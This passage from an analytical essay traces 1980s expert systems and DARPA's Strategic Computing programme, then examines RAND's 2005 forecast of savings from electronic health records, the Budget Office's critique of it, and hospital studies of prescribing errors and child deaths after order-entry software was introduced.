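Expert-system builders, who called themselves knowledge engineers, would interview a specialist for weeks or months and try to turn the answers into if-then rules. The National Bureau of Standards (1982) explained that this work had become central because researchers had found that, for many problems, expert knowledge mattered more than a clever search method. DARPA called this work the most time-consuming part of building an expert system and placed "heavy emphasis" on it. Researchers had already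 built tools to help. According to *Advanced Information Systems*, MYCIN's rules were difficult to set up and its errors difficult to trace, so its developers added a second expert system, TEIRESIAS, whose expertise was MYCIN itself.

The other problem the field took up was *brittleness*. Programs tended to do well on the cases their rules covered but fail absurdly on cases just outside them. Douglas Lenat, who began a long project in 1984 to give computers common sense, liked to point out that a medical program asked about a rusty old car might diagnose measles.

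Both problems deserved the attention, and both were barriers in the sense Brown and Michael describe, since a system that lacked knowledge or failed on unusual cases could not deliver the promised benefit. DARPA's list of needed advances in expert systems covers explanation, uncertain data, more flexible control, greater capacity, faster inference, cooperation between systems and better tools for programmers. These are all properties of the program or aids to building it. The list does not cover who would keep 20,000 rules correct as weapons and tactics changed, or who would be responsible for a bad recommendation.

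DARPA gave users some consideration. It planned to test the pilot's assistant repeatedly in simulators with combat pilots, and it recorded commanders' worries about autonomous systems during the transition from peace to war, when the rules for opening fire can change quickly.

### What outsiders asked

In 1986, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe began observing American laboratories that built expert systems. *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) described how knowledge engineers treated expertise as something complete in a specialist's head that only had to be extracted, which is why they spoke of a "bottleneck". They usually questioned one expert in conversation and seldom watched that expert at work, so much of what a doctor does never came up, such as telephoning a colleague or noticing that a patient looks worse than the chart suggests. In *Blaming the User in Medical Informatics*, Forsythe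 found that when doctors did not adopt a system, its builders tended to blame the doctors' resistance.

Forsythe's account explains why engineers favoured technical problems and also how they could mistake other problems for technical ones. An engineer who believes that knowledge consists of rules will take a mismatch between the program and the hospital ward as a sign of missing rules, and will respond with another interview. The evidence comes from a few laboratories and Forsythe's own judgement of what was typical, so it is better at showing how non-technical problems could be neglected than how often they were.

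The military plan drew criticism sooner. In 1984, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, of the new group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, published an assessment of Strategic Computing. They argued that an AI system, like any other computer system, may act wrongly in a situation its designers did not anticipate, and that nobody should rely on one where a mistake could be devastating. In the radar story, DARPA saw a rigid program that a more intelligent one could replace. In the critics' view, the more intelligent program would have its own equivalent of the four planes, and its users would trust it more.

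The physicist and programmer Jonathan Jacky brought similar doubts to a wider public in 1985 with an article in *The Atlantic* on the unreliability of software for missile defence. Jacky later collected it with other pieces in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*. According to Gizmodo, the heated debate over Strategic Computing took place in the same academic community that stood to receive the money. These critics worked in computing, though outside the programme. Ornstein had helped build the first machines of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, with DARPA's funds.

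Lawyers and regulators took up the question of who was responsible for a program's mistakes. In 1985 Randolph Miller, a doctor who had helped build INTERNIST, wrote with a philosopher and a lawyer about whether courts would treat an advisory program as a product, whose maker can be liable for a defect even without negligence, or as a service, whose provider is liable only for negligence. Two years later the US Food and Drug Administration published a draft policy on medical software that proposed leaving most advisory programs alone as long as there was room for "competent human intervention" before the program's output affected a patient. The draft relied on doctors to catch mistakes, which works if they have the time and knowledge to notice them. The MYCIN study had not tested whether they did.

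### What became of the systems

The best-known commercial success was XCON, written by John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, began using it in 1980 to check customers' orders for VAX computers. An order might list dozens of parts, and XCON worked out whether they fitted together and what was missing. The task was narrow, errors cost money rather than lives, and the program did the job well.

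The company then had to keep XCON up to date with its catalogue. Bachant and McDermott reported in *R1 Revisited* (1984) that the system had grown from fewer than 1,000 rules to more than 3,000 in about four years. By 1987, according to a paper by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, it had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. They wrote that it performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, and that the company was developing a new programming language, RIME, to make the rules manageable.

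DARPA had presented expert systems' ability to be changed quickly as a strength. This was probably true of systems with a few hundred rules, but in systems with thousands, each new rule could interfere with old ones, a difficulty Schwartz and colleagues described in medicine. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) likewise reserved the simplest way of building these programs for small bodies of knowledge that rarely change.

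Digital's staff published this problem themselves, which is slight evidence against the idea that promoters keep quiet about failures that follow success. But Digital both owned and used XCON and had to pay for its upkeep, and its staff published the warning seven years after the company had started to depend on the program.

In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) used a telephone survey to trace an important subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. Between 1987 and 1992, most of these systems fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. The main reasons for the losses were that users did not accept a system, its developers left, nobody managed the move from development to maintenance, or the organisation's priorities changed. Technical performance and economic return did not appear to explain the losses.

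The result looks different from how the industry described itself. For its 1990 market review, *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?*, Cutter Information Corp. asked vendors about their sales and customers and spoke to selected users, a method it called less than scientific. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* searched publications and found records of 440 systems in use. People tend to write such papers when a system is new, so the 440 would still include a system that its owner switched off two years later. Gill's telephone calls were a way of finding out whether a system had been switched off.

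Gill's study does not compare expert systems with ordinary business software from the same years, so the survival of a third of the expert systems could be a poor record or a normal one. Managers of ordinary software, such as payroll systems, would also have recognized the four reasons for disuse.

### Was the technology simply too weak?

The absence of research on how expert systems failed on hospital wards has a simpler explanation than the influence of visions. Hardly any of these systems were used on wards, because they were not good enough.

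A designer of medical expert systems in 1979 could reasonably have thought it too early to worry about liability. MYCIN covered a few kinds of infection, ran on a large research computer and needed users to enter facts that the hospital kept on paper. Looking back on the 1970 prediction, Schwartz and colleagues wrote that nearly all the successes of rule-based systems had been outside medicine, where the problems were narrower and an occasional mistake was tolerable. In Britain, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins surveyed working expert systems for the government's Alvey programme, another response to Japan, and found them relatively simple in form and scope. In *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern similarly suggests that Strategic Computing had mixed results because it was too early for many of its goals.

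The explanation fits less well outside medicine. The systems in Gill's survey had mostly met their technical and economic objectives, but their owners dropped them anyway. XCON's maintenance problem grew because the program was useful enough to keep. In both cases the technology was good enough to expose deployment problems.

Some of the problems had been visible in hospitals for a decade before MYCIN's test, so anyone planning a medical expert system in the 1970s could have known about them. *Digital Futures Past* (Greene and Lea, 2019) describes a project that began at Massachusetts General Hospital in 1962 to put patient records on a shared computer. Octo Barnett, who joined in 1964, came to worry that the engineers cared more about the design of their network than about the hospital's daily work. The record system could be offline for hours, and the programs ran only for days or weeks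 at a time, with the researchers operating them. In 1968 Barnett wrote of an "awesome gap between the hopes or claims and the realities". Weak machinery caused part of that gap, but by Barnett's account another cause was that doctors, engineers, hospitals and computer firms did not understand one another, which a better computer would not have fixed.

Many people knew about the neglected problems, even though the research on them was left undone. This is the main difficulty for the claim that visions caused the neglect. Schwartz listed legal and organisational costs in 1970. In 1979, the year of the MYCIN study, Szolovits and Pauker published a paper on how a program's intended audience should affect its design. Yu and colleagues named the open questions in print.

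Hammond (1987) offers a reason, unrelated to any vision of AI, why researchers neglected how their systems would be used. No hospital could afford a computer, so federal grants paid for the early patient-management systems. On this account, because users were not paying, developers often built what they wanted and did not have to win over those who wanted nothing to do with the system.

Schwartz's 1970 article gives the social costs of medical computing a central place. His 1987 article, on why the revolution had not happened, discusses the programs' reasoning almost exclusively and cites "major intellectual and technical problems" as obstacles. Between the two articles, the field had acquired laboratories, grants and a shared list of technical problems. Schwartz may have changed emphasis because the early programs had failed on technical grounds, or because a field organised around knowledge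 and inference had made technical problems the natural thing to discuss. One author's change of emphasis is not enough to show which explanation is right.

The case that visions had influence is strongest for Strategic Computing, whose funded plan set numerical targets for the promised applications. Even there, the outcome is hard to judge. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme, notes that there are few measures for judging an effort with so many different aims. A comparison with a field that had similar software and funding but no grand promise would help, but no one has found such a field.

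If the weakness explanation is right, researchers should have started looking for the errors clinical software caused once it became good enough for hospitals to depend on. By 2005 some American hospitals had depended on electronic prescribing for years, but Koppel and colleagues found that few researchers had looked for the errors it caused.

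## A forecast: the savings promised from electronic health records

The best-known promise about this software also dates from 2005. In 2003 the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation in California, began a study of electronic records in American health care, partly to advise the government on how to increase their use. The researchers therefore took wider use as a goal before they had estimated what it was worth. Cerner, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Johnson and Johnson, and Xerox paid for the work, and an independent committee guided it. In September 2005 Hillestad and colleagues published the main result, the estimated savings of $81 billion a year, in the journal *Health Affairs*.

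### How the researchers reached the figure

Most of the total comes from one short formula, which Bigelow, Fonkych and Girosi (2005) set out in *Technical Executive Summary*:

saving in year t = s × B × N × (p in year t − p in 2004)

B is what a doctor or hospital spends each year on some task, and s is the share of that spending that the software removes. N is the number of doctors or hospitals in the country, and p is the fraction of them that have adopted the software. Their example is a doctor who pays $7,000 a year to have dictated notes typed up and saves half of it. If 400,000 doctors had the same costs, and adoption rose from 15% to 90%, the country would save:

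0.5 × $7,000 × 400,000 × (0.90 − 0.15) = $1.05 billion a year

The researchers did this for ten kinds of cost, five in hospitals and five in doctors' offices. They calculated savings of $77.4 billion for the fifteenth year. The largest items were shorter hospital stays, at $34.7 billion, and nurses' administrative time, at $13.7 billion. Avoiding harmful drug events would save roughly another $4.5 billion, which brings the total to the published figure.

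B and N came from national statistics, but good values of s were scarce. The researchers searched journals and unpublished reports, and where studies disagreed, they used the spread of results to simulate a range of outcomes. RAND (2006) reported that another RAND team had reviewed 257 studies of health information technology and found that a quarter came from just four academic institutions, all early adopters. Savings measured there may be a poor guide to what an ordinary hospital would save.

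Hillestad and colleagues used "potential" savings to mean those that would follow if linked systems "are adopted widely and used effectively", and wrote that they were not predicting what would happen. Under their conditions, nine in ten hospitals and doctors would have to adopt the software, and the systems would have to exchange information. Hospitals would also have to reorganise their work and sometimes cut resources, because software that frees an hour of nursing time saves money only if the hospital then pays for fewer hours.

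### The fifteenth year

In July 2008 Hillestad explained the forecast to the Senate Finance Committee. The testimony, *The Potential Benefits and Costs of Increased Adoption of Health Information Technology* (2008), put the savings at about $80 billion a year once 90% of hospitals and doctors had adopted the systems, which might take 10 to 15 years. Getting there would cost $120 billion over 15 years, and the net savings over that period would be $510 billion. Dividing by 15 gives the yearly averages:

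- Costs: 120 ÷ 15 = $8 billion
- Net savings: 510 ÷ 15 = $34 billion
- Savings before costs: (510 + 120) ÷ 15 = $42 billion

The 2005 paper has the same pattern, with savings of $21.3 billion in year 5, $59.2 billion in year 10 and $77.4 billion in year 15. The famous figure is therefore the saving in the final year, before costs. Hillestad told the senators that $80 billion was 4% of what Americans spent on health care, but the average net saving was 1.7%.

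Hillestad gave the committee all the numbers needed to work this out. Hillestad had been less careful three years earlier, in a slide from the briefing *Can Information Technology Transform Health Care?* (Hillestad, 2005). The slide listed savings of about $77 billion a year at 90% adoption next to costs of about $10 billion a year, and ended with "Government should act now".

### How the errors left the model

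The researchers knew of studies in which software had saved nothing or had made matters worse. They chose to treat such results as probable signs of "ineffective or not-yet-effective implementation". Here too, "implementation" was the explanation for poor results, and the researchers settled on it in advance for a whole class of findings.

The team treated errors caused by electronic ordering in much the same way. In 2008 Hillestad told the Senate that they had assumed these errors would decrease, either because the systems would improve or because the ones that caused errors would not spread.

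The idea that bad systems would not spread is hard to reconcile with the rest of the testimony. Hillestad argued for subsidies because hospitals and doctors pay for the systems while insurers and patients receive most of the benefit. But a hospital that gains little from preventing errors also has less reason to reject a system that causes them. Subsidies would then help spread good and bad systems alike, unless the payment rules distinguished between them.

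Leaving out the new errors hardly changed the forecast savings, which would still have been about $77 billion even if those errors had cancelled the entire safety benefit. The omission mattered much more for the promise to patients, which by 2008 was as many as 2.2 million fewer harmful drug events a year. Nobody subtracted the new errors from that number, though it was the obvious correction to make.

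### The Budget Office's objections

The first objections appeared in the same issue of *Health Affairs* as the forecast. According to *Projected Savings from Electronic Medical Records Called Illusory* (2005), published by Physicians for a National Health Program (PNHP), David Himmelstein and Steffie Woolhandler of Harvard Medical School pointed out that computer vendors had been promising such savings for 30 years. They also objected that the forecast relied on linking different hospitals' systems, which nobody had yet managed. PNHP campaigns for national health insurance, so it had reason to dislike a cheaper remedy.

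The criticism that Congress noticed came from its own Budget Office in May 2008. In *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology*, Hagen and Richmond (2008) concluded that the forecast was not an appropriate guide to how much a law would save. Their objections mostly concern s and p in the formula.

They argued that s was too high because the researchers had relied only on studies that found savings. Suppose ten hospitals install a system, and six cut a cost by 10% while four cut nothing, so the average saving is 6%. A researcher who excludes the four as badly run will use 10%, and the forecast for a country whose hospitals resemble those ten will be two thirds too high.

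Critics also complained that the forecast described what was possible and ignored how Americans pay for care. Insurers usually pay for each service, so a doctor whose software prevents a duplicate test may lose the fee for it. About half of doctors worked in small practices, where the person who fetched the paper charts often also booked appointments and sent the bills, so getting rid of the charts would not save a salary.

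The largest projected saving, from shorter hospital stays, rested on three studies. Two were each done at a single hospital and reported reductions of 5% and 30%. The third used data from 1996, when pressure from insurers was already making hospitals cut costs. Hagen and Richmond added that if software shortens a stay by speeding up procedures, the hospital still pays for those procedures but does so sooner.

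The objection to p concerned the baseline. RAND's researchers measured adoption against its level in 2004, as if nobody would have bought a system afterwards without a change in policy. The Budget Office measures a law against what would happen without it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act* (2009) gives the Budget Office's later estimates for the 2009 law. It expected 45% of hospitals to have adopted the technology by 2019 without the law and 70% with it, a difference of 25 percentage points. Starting from about 20% in 2004, RAND's formula would attribute a rise of 50 points to the law. Surveys define adoption differently, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of baseline alone could halve the estimated savings from hospitals.

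Hillestad, who had commented on CBO's paper as an outside reviewer, replied in a letter with Robert Brook, the head of RAND's health unit. According to Nextgov's *Feud erupts over forecasts of health IT's long-term costs*, they defended their analysis as peer-reviewed and transparent, and complained that the critics offered no other way to measure the savings. They also argued that their estimate was conservative because it left out benefits such as better health. That last point has some merit, since the model excluded long-term care and malpractice costs, among other things. CBO answered that such benefits would require many changes beyond buying software, and that nothing in the letter altered its conclusions.

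RAND and the Budget Office could both be right, because they were answering different questions. RAND had estimated what a reformed health system could save with good software, while the Budget Office estimated what a particular law would save in the existing system. Legislators deciding how to vote needed the Budget Office's kind of estimate.

### How the conditions fell away

Some accounts of the forecast dropped some of its qualifications from the start. On 14 September 2005 the Commonwealth Fund (2005) reported that the technology "would slice $162 billion a year" from the nation's health care bill. It kept the conditions of wide and effective use but changed "could" to "would", and the figure included speculative savings from preventing and managing chronic disease.

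Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign promised to invest $10 billion a year for five years in electronic records. Citing RAND, it said they would save up to $77 billion a year if most hospitals and doctors' offices adopted them, but it left out RAND's conditions about linked systems and changed ways of working. The campaign relied on these savings, which were part of the $120 billion to $200 billion a year that it expected its health plan to save. It also promised the average family $2,500 off its insurance premiums. Harvard Magazine's *Obama's Harvard Health Plan* traces the $2,500 figure to a 2007 memo by three Harvard professors. One of them, David Blumenthal, later ran the federal programme for electronic records.

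By March 2009 the figure seems to have been quoted without its remaining conditions. *Obama's Digital Records Plan No Panacea* (Spak, 2009) summarised a newspaper article in which two Harvard doctors objected to Obama's statement that moving to electronic records would save some $80 billion a year. This account is third-hand, and Obama may have said more.

Other advocates were more careful and promoted the technology without dropping the conditions. *Health Information Technology*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, made the $77 billion in savings conditional on a programme "properly designed and executed". The Center for American Progress, on the left, wanted federal investment but quoted the average saving of $40 billion a year over 15 years.

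### What the forecast did to the law

Congress passed the HITECH Act as part of the economic stimulus bill that Obama signed on 17 February 2009. The act's main instrument was incentive payments to doctors and hospitals through Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans (Congressional Budget Office, 2009). Nextgov's *Where are the electronic health record savings?* (2013) reports that $27 billion was set aside for these payments.

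The New York Times' *In 2nd Look, Few Savings From Digital Health Records* (2013) reported that the forecast had helped drive the growth of the electronic records industry and encouraged the government to spend billions. Two of RAND's own staff, Kellermann and Jones (2013), agreed in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises* that it "helped energize federal efforts" to promote the technology. Researchers like to think their work matters, but by then this influence was awkward to claim, which makes their statement more believable.

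The timing suggests that the forecast played a smaller role, because electronic records were already on the agenda when it appeared. Hagen and Richmond note that the Bush administration had set a goal in 2004 of making them available to most Americans within ten years, and had appointed a national coordinator to pursue it. Hillary Clinton and Newt Gingrich already supported the technology, and Edward Kennedy had introduced a bill.

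The official estimate of the law's effects did not rely on the forecast either. The Budget Office expected the law to save Medicare and Medicaid a total of about $12.5 billion through 2019, whereas Hillestad and colleagues had expected Medicare alone to save about $23 billion a year at 90% adoption. When the Budget Office published its criticism in May 2008, Mathews (2008) reported in *CBO Questions Savings From Digital Health-Care Records* that it had hurt the prospects for broad legislation. The law passed nine months later, after an election and during a recession that made Congress eager to spend.

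The forecast probably made an existing policy easier to defend, but none of these accounts identifies a vote or a clause that would have been different without it.

### Could any result have counted against it?

In 2013 Kellermann and Jones, both then at RAND, compared the forecast with what had happened. About 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals had at least a basic electronic record system. Most systems could not exchange information, as Himmelstein and Woolhandler had feared. Kellermann and Jones wrote that the systems worked more like frequent-flyer cards, which tie the customer to one company, than like bank cards, which give access to an account anywhere. Many clinicians found the systems hard to use, and the evidence of gains in safety and productivity was mixed. Meanwhile, annual health spending had grown from $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion.

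Kellermann and Jones also found a cost that RAND's formula left out. The forecasters had counted the costs that software would remove, but had not considered that it might also help hospitals charge more. Conversable Economist's *Why Has Health Information Technology Been Ineffective?* (2013) recounts that the pair cited a *New York Times* investigation into hospital bills. Hospitals received $1 billion more from Medicare in 2010 than five years earlier, partly because they had changed their billing codes for emergency patients. Regulators said that doctors had changed their billing too. Kellermann and Jones observed that many vendors' main goal was to support documentation and billing, so in this respect the software was probably working as its buyers wished.

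Kellermann and Jones attributed the missing savings to the design, implementation and use of the systems, not to the forecast. They wrote that once the 2005 preconditions were met, the predicted benefits "should be realized as well". According to RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise* (2013), they thought future investments needed a compelling vision to guide them.

Together with the treatment of the earlier studies, this conclusion leaves little that could count against the forecast. The forecasters blamed implementation when a study from before 2005 found no savings, and their colleagues blamed design and use when no national savings had appeared by 2013. Unless someone defines "used effectively" without mentioning savings, any hospital that saves nothing has by definition not used its system effectively.

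2013 was a weak test of RAND's forecast. RAND had put hospital adoption at 20–25% around 2004, and it was 27% in 2013, so its formula would have predicted hardly any savings from hospitals. Total spending is also weak evidence, because it can rise for many reasons even while software reduces some costs.

*Digital Records May Not Cut Health Costs, Study Cautions* (Lohr, 2012) describes a study which found that computerised records may lead doctors to order expensive tests more often, although RAND had counted on fewer tests. *Health IT benefits called into question*, from Healthcare IT News, describes a later RAND review in which nearly 20% of the studies of efficiency had negative results. Estimates of the effect on costs ranged from a 75% decrease to a 69% increase, with many clustered around increases of 6% to 12%.

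In RAND's *Extrapolating Evidence of Health Information Technology Savings and Costs*, Girosi, Meili and Scoville (2005) calculated that savings would be five times the costs, and argued that the investment would still pay off if a large part of the savings never arrived. The claim that it would still pay off can be tested, because it is false if hospitals and doctors achieve less than about a fifth of the predicted savings.

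A fair test of the rest of the forecast would look at organisations that met its conditions. Kaiser Permanente both insures and treats its patients, so it keeps what it saves. Hagen and Richmond found the most promising results in organisations of this kind. In some regions where Kaiser had installed electronic records, its doctors replaced unnecessary office visits with telephone calls and e-mails. These results support the forecast that electronic records would save money if its conditions were met, but they also show how much of American health care would have had to change to meet them.

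The Budget Office's prediction was easier to check because it had fewer conditions. The office expected 70% of hospitals to have adopted the technology by 2019, and by then nearly all had electronic records. A survey was enough to show that the office had been too pessimistic about adoption.

### England, where the state made the promise

In 2002 the government launched the National Programme for IT in England, which aimed to give every NHS patient an electronic care record by 2010 through central contracts with a few large suppliers. RAND had only assumed wide adoption, but the government committed to delivering it, with a date and a budget that auditors could check.

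The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported in May 2011 that the £2.7 billion spent so far on care records systems had not been value for money. It had no confidence that the remaining £4.3 billion would be better spent. In September the government announced it would dismantle the programme. In 2013 the auditors reviewed the health department's final statement of the programme's benefits. The department had counted £3.7 billion in benefits by March 2012, against £7.3 billion in costs, and expected about two thirds of the total benefits to arrive later.

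## Observation in hospitals: the errors the forecast left out

Budget officials and auditors examined the money in these forecasts. Researchers on hospital wards found, partly by accident, the prescribing errors that Hillestad and colleagues expected redesign to remove. In 2002 the sociologist Ross Koppel and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began interviewing junior doctors at a 750-bed teaching hospital about stress and other causes of prescribing mistakes. The doctors kept bringing up the ordering software. The researchers wrote in *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* that they had not expected this and would have missed it without open-ended questions.

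### What the junior doctors described

Koppel and colleagues held five focus groups and 32 long interviews with doctors, nurses, pharmacists and managers, and followed staff as they worked. They then wrote a questionnaire, and 261 of the 291 junior doctors who regularly used the software completed it. They identified 22 kinds of error that the software made easier. Ten arose because the hospital's computer systems did not share information, and twelve because the software's screens and rules did not fit the way people worked.

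One of the 22 errors arose from how the pharmacy stocked drugs. The ordering screen listed the units in stock, which the pharmacy chose for purchasing reasons. If a drug's usual dose was 20 or 30 milligrams but the pharmacy stocked it in 10-milligram units, a doctor who seldom prescribed it might take 10 milligrams for the usual dose and order half or a third of what the patient needed. In the previous three months, 73% of the doctors had used the screen to find a low dose for an unfamiliar drug, and about one in ten did so daily. The list of stock was accurate, so the software had not malfunctioned.

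Another error arose because the software made ordering a drug and cancelling one separate steps. To move a patient from a dose every eight hours to one every six, a doctor had to enter the new order and then find and cancel the old one. A patient's drugs could be spread over up to 20 screens. If the doctor missed the old order, the patient could receive both. Half of the doctors reported delays of several hours in cancelling a drug for this reason, and 72% had been unsure what a patient was taking because they could not see all the drugs together.

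Some errors arose because hospitals used both paper and computers. Approval for an antibiotic usually lasted three days, and on the second day staff put a reminder sticker on the patient's paper chart. Doctors ordered drugs on the computer and often did not see the sticker, so the treatment lapsed. Of those surveyed, 83% had seen this happen.

The paper's abstract exaggerates how common the problems were, giving the impression that three quarters of the doctors met each risk at least weekly. In the detailed results, between 22% and 55% did, depending on the risk. The questionnaire covered only 10 of the 22 risks, and it measured risky situations, not injuries to patients. Pharmacists checked every order and rejected about 4%, so they presumably caught many of the mistakes.

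Koppel and colleagues offered several reasons why so few people had looked for these errors. Earlier researchers had mostly measured how many errors the software prevented. Doctors and nurses tend to work around a problem and move on, managers blame problems on poor training or disobedience, and hospitals record errors erratically. These reasons fit the theory that once people accept a technology's promise, nobody is responsible for asking what else it does. Yet the money for the study that exposed these errors came from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal agency that was also spending more than $139 million to promote and evaluate health software.

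### The replies to Koppel

Advocates of the software quickly objected, as Chin (2005) reported in *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds*. Eclipsys, which made the system, said the researchers had studied a first-generation product at a single hospital. The company no longer sold it, and the hospital had since installed its successor, which fixed many of the faults. David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, whose research had found that electronic ordering cut medication errors by up to 80%, said Koppel had not measured whether errors had gone up or down.

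Koppel agreed that the system was old and that newer ones lacked many of its faults, and pointed out that the paper had stated its limits. But Koppel said that newer systems had introduced errors of their own and that hospitals using them showed the same pattern.

Bates's objection was sound. Koppel's evidence cannot show whether the software was more dangerous than paper, and later evidence suggests it was usually safer. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled 16 studies of hospitals that had replaced paper orders. Medication errors fell by about half, and so did preventable injuries from drugs, which six of the studies counted. These totals include any new errors the software caused, if the researchers detected them. Thirteen of the studies compared a hospital before and after the switch, so other improvements may explain part of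 the fall. The analysis also left out children. PSNet, a federal website on patient safety, describes a study of hospitalised children in which fewer serious errors reached patients but injuries from drugs did not decline. Still, the forecasters were probably right that electronic prescribing would prevent many more errors than it caused.

The criticism that the study covered only one hospital applies to the percentages, which could easily differ elsewhere. It matters less for the list of 22 errors, because one hospital is enough to show that a hazard exists. The product had also held as much as 60% of its market, and many hospitals were still using it.

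The software's age is only a partly convincing explanation for the errors. A newer system can have bigger type and show the patient's name on every screen, but it would not automatically prevent errors caused by using the pharmacy's stock list as a guide to dosing or by leaving a reminder on a paper chart, because those errors come from the way departments are connected. Carolyn Clancy, the director of AHRQ, which had funded the study, gave almost the opposite explanation from Eclipsys. She said the findings were typical of products early in their use and that hospitals would go through a learning period. But the software dated from the late 1960s, and the hospital had used it for five years when the study began.

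Both explanations treated the errors as belonging to a stage that would pass, whether the product was too old or too new. They placed the failure outside the technology, which made looking for it in the next system seem less urgent. In *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*, Koppel (2005) also blamed the way hospitals used the software, but told them to keep examining it for as long as they used it, since every change creates new risks, and to fix quickly whatever made matters worse.

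### Consequences in hospitals where the software succeeded

Researchers can test whether such problems fade with experience. In *Types of Unintended Consequences Related to Computerized Provider Order Entry*, Campbell, Sittig and colleagues (2006) began with 79 examples of unwanted effects from a panel of experts. They then collected 245 more by visiting five hospitals that had adopted electronic ordering successfully, and sorted all of them into nine types. From most to least frequent, these were more work for clinicians, a poor fit with the ward's routines, endless demands for upkeep, continued use of paper, changes in communication, negative emotions, new kinds of error, shifts in power, and overdependence on the technology.

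Koppel's 22 errors would mostly belong to the seventh type, so his list covered only a small part of what changed. Many of the other effects arise because the software works and people rely on it. For example, researchers on the same project described an "illusion of communication", in which a doctor assumes that once an order is in the computer, the right nurse will see it and act. With paper orders, the doctor might have told the nurse in person.

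Ash, Sittig and colleagues then telephoned every American hospital they could find that used electronic ordering and interviewed representatives of 176, as reported in *The Extent and Importance of Unintended Consequences* (2007). They asked about eight of the nine types, leaving out paper because it had come to seem a useful temporary aid. Between 72% and 88% of respondents rated six of the types as moderately to very important. None of the ratings varied with how long a hospital had used the software, which ranged from six months to 25 years.

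That result counts against the assumption that the problems were early ones that would fade with experience. A study that followed the same hospitals over time would be stronger evidence, because the first hospitals to adopt may have had worse software. Each hospital's ratings are also one person's opinion, and fewer than half of the eligible hospitals took part.

Only 47% of the representatives rated new kinds of error as moderately to very important, and 9% said their hospital had none. At Koppel's hospital, more than half the junior doctors reported each problem in the detailed results. The certainty trough predicts a gap like this if the representatives worked further from the bedside than the junior doctors. But the two surveys asked different questions in different hospitals, so the comparison is only suggestive.

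### Deaths in children's hospitals

In October 2002 the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced ordering software made by Cerner, which later co-sponsored RAND's forecast. According to The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006), the hospital wanted to be one of the first American children's hospitals to enter every order electronically, and researchers there found fewer harmful drug events after the change.

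Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, also expected to find fewer deaths. They studied 1,942 children whom other hospitals had sent to Pittsburgh for specialist care in the 13 months before the change and the 5 months after it. Before the change, 39 of 1,394 children died. Afterwards, 36 of 548 died; at the old rate, about 15 would have. Adjusted for other differences between the children, the odds of dying were 3.28 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

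The hospital had made the switch in six days. Staff could no longer order drugs for a child who was still on the way, because the software accepted orders only for registered patients. Once an order was entered, a nurse had to activate it and the pharmacy had to process it before anyone could give the drug. Sometimes the computer seemed to freeze. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, a letter to the journal by Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), notes that the hospital had also moved the dispensing of drugs to a central pharmacy and changed staff roles. The study cannot separate the effects of the software from the effects of these changes, and the researchers said that its design ruled out any statement about cause. The period after the switch also fell mostly in winter, although a comparison with the same five months a year earlier still showed an increase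 in mortality.

Two studies in other cities looked for the same effect. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) examined a children's intensive care unit in Seattle that had installed the same software. *Mortality before and after initiation of a computerized physician order entry system* (Keene, Ashton and colleagues, 2007) examined the children's and newborn units at Montefiore Medical Center in New York.

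| Hospital and study | Patients | Months before and after | Death rate before | Death rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, Han and colleagues | 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals | 13 and 5 | 2.80% | 6.57% |
| Seattle, Del Beccaro and colleagues | 2,533 patients in intensive care | 13 and 13 | 4.22% | 3.46% |
| New York, Keene and colleagues | 1,291 children and newborns in intensive care | 12 and 6 | 3.16% | 2.41% |

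Neither fall was statistically significant. Only nine children died at Montefiore after the change, so the study could have missed a moderate rise, but probably not a tripling of the odds. At Stanford, researchers found that deaths across an entire children's hospital fell 20% in the 18 months after installation, though Stanford Medicine (2010) acknowledged that other improvements in care may have contributed.

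In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006), seven specialists in hospital software concluded that the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies were almost impossible to compare because the hospitals had introduced the software so differently. Before Seattle switched, the leaders of the two hospitals met to work out what had gone wrong in Pittsburgh. Del Beccaro and colleagues recounted that Seattle prepared standard sets of orders to save time, kept a way to get drugs in an emergency without the computer, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* reports that Pittsburgh's staff later reversed the rise in deaths, and that Stanford also learned from the hospitals that had gone first.

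Poor implementation is therefore a fair explanation for the deaths in Pittsburgh. The RAND team had assumed in advance that poor results came from poor implementation, but the hospitals had some evidence for it, because deaths did not rise where the same software was introduced with better preparation. The comparison was possible only because Pittsburgh's doctors had counted deaths. If they had counted only drug errors, which the software was meant to reduce, the project would have looked like a success.

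These cases also come closer than most to showing that neglecting a failure does harm. A slower introduction might have saved some of the children who died, and Seattle's experience gives some reason to think so, but no one can be sure from a before-and-after study at one hospital. The sequence of events also does not show that a vision caused the neglect, although the goal of being among the first to go fully electronic may help explain the six-day switch.

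### Contracts and missing reports

The Seattle hospital made its changes around the end of 2003, two years before the Pittsburgh figures appeared in a journal, so it depended on candid conversations with the Pittsburgh hospital. In March 2009, the month after Congress passed the HITECH Act, Koppel and the software designer David Kreda reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that many contracts discouraged such conversations.

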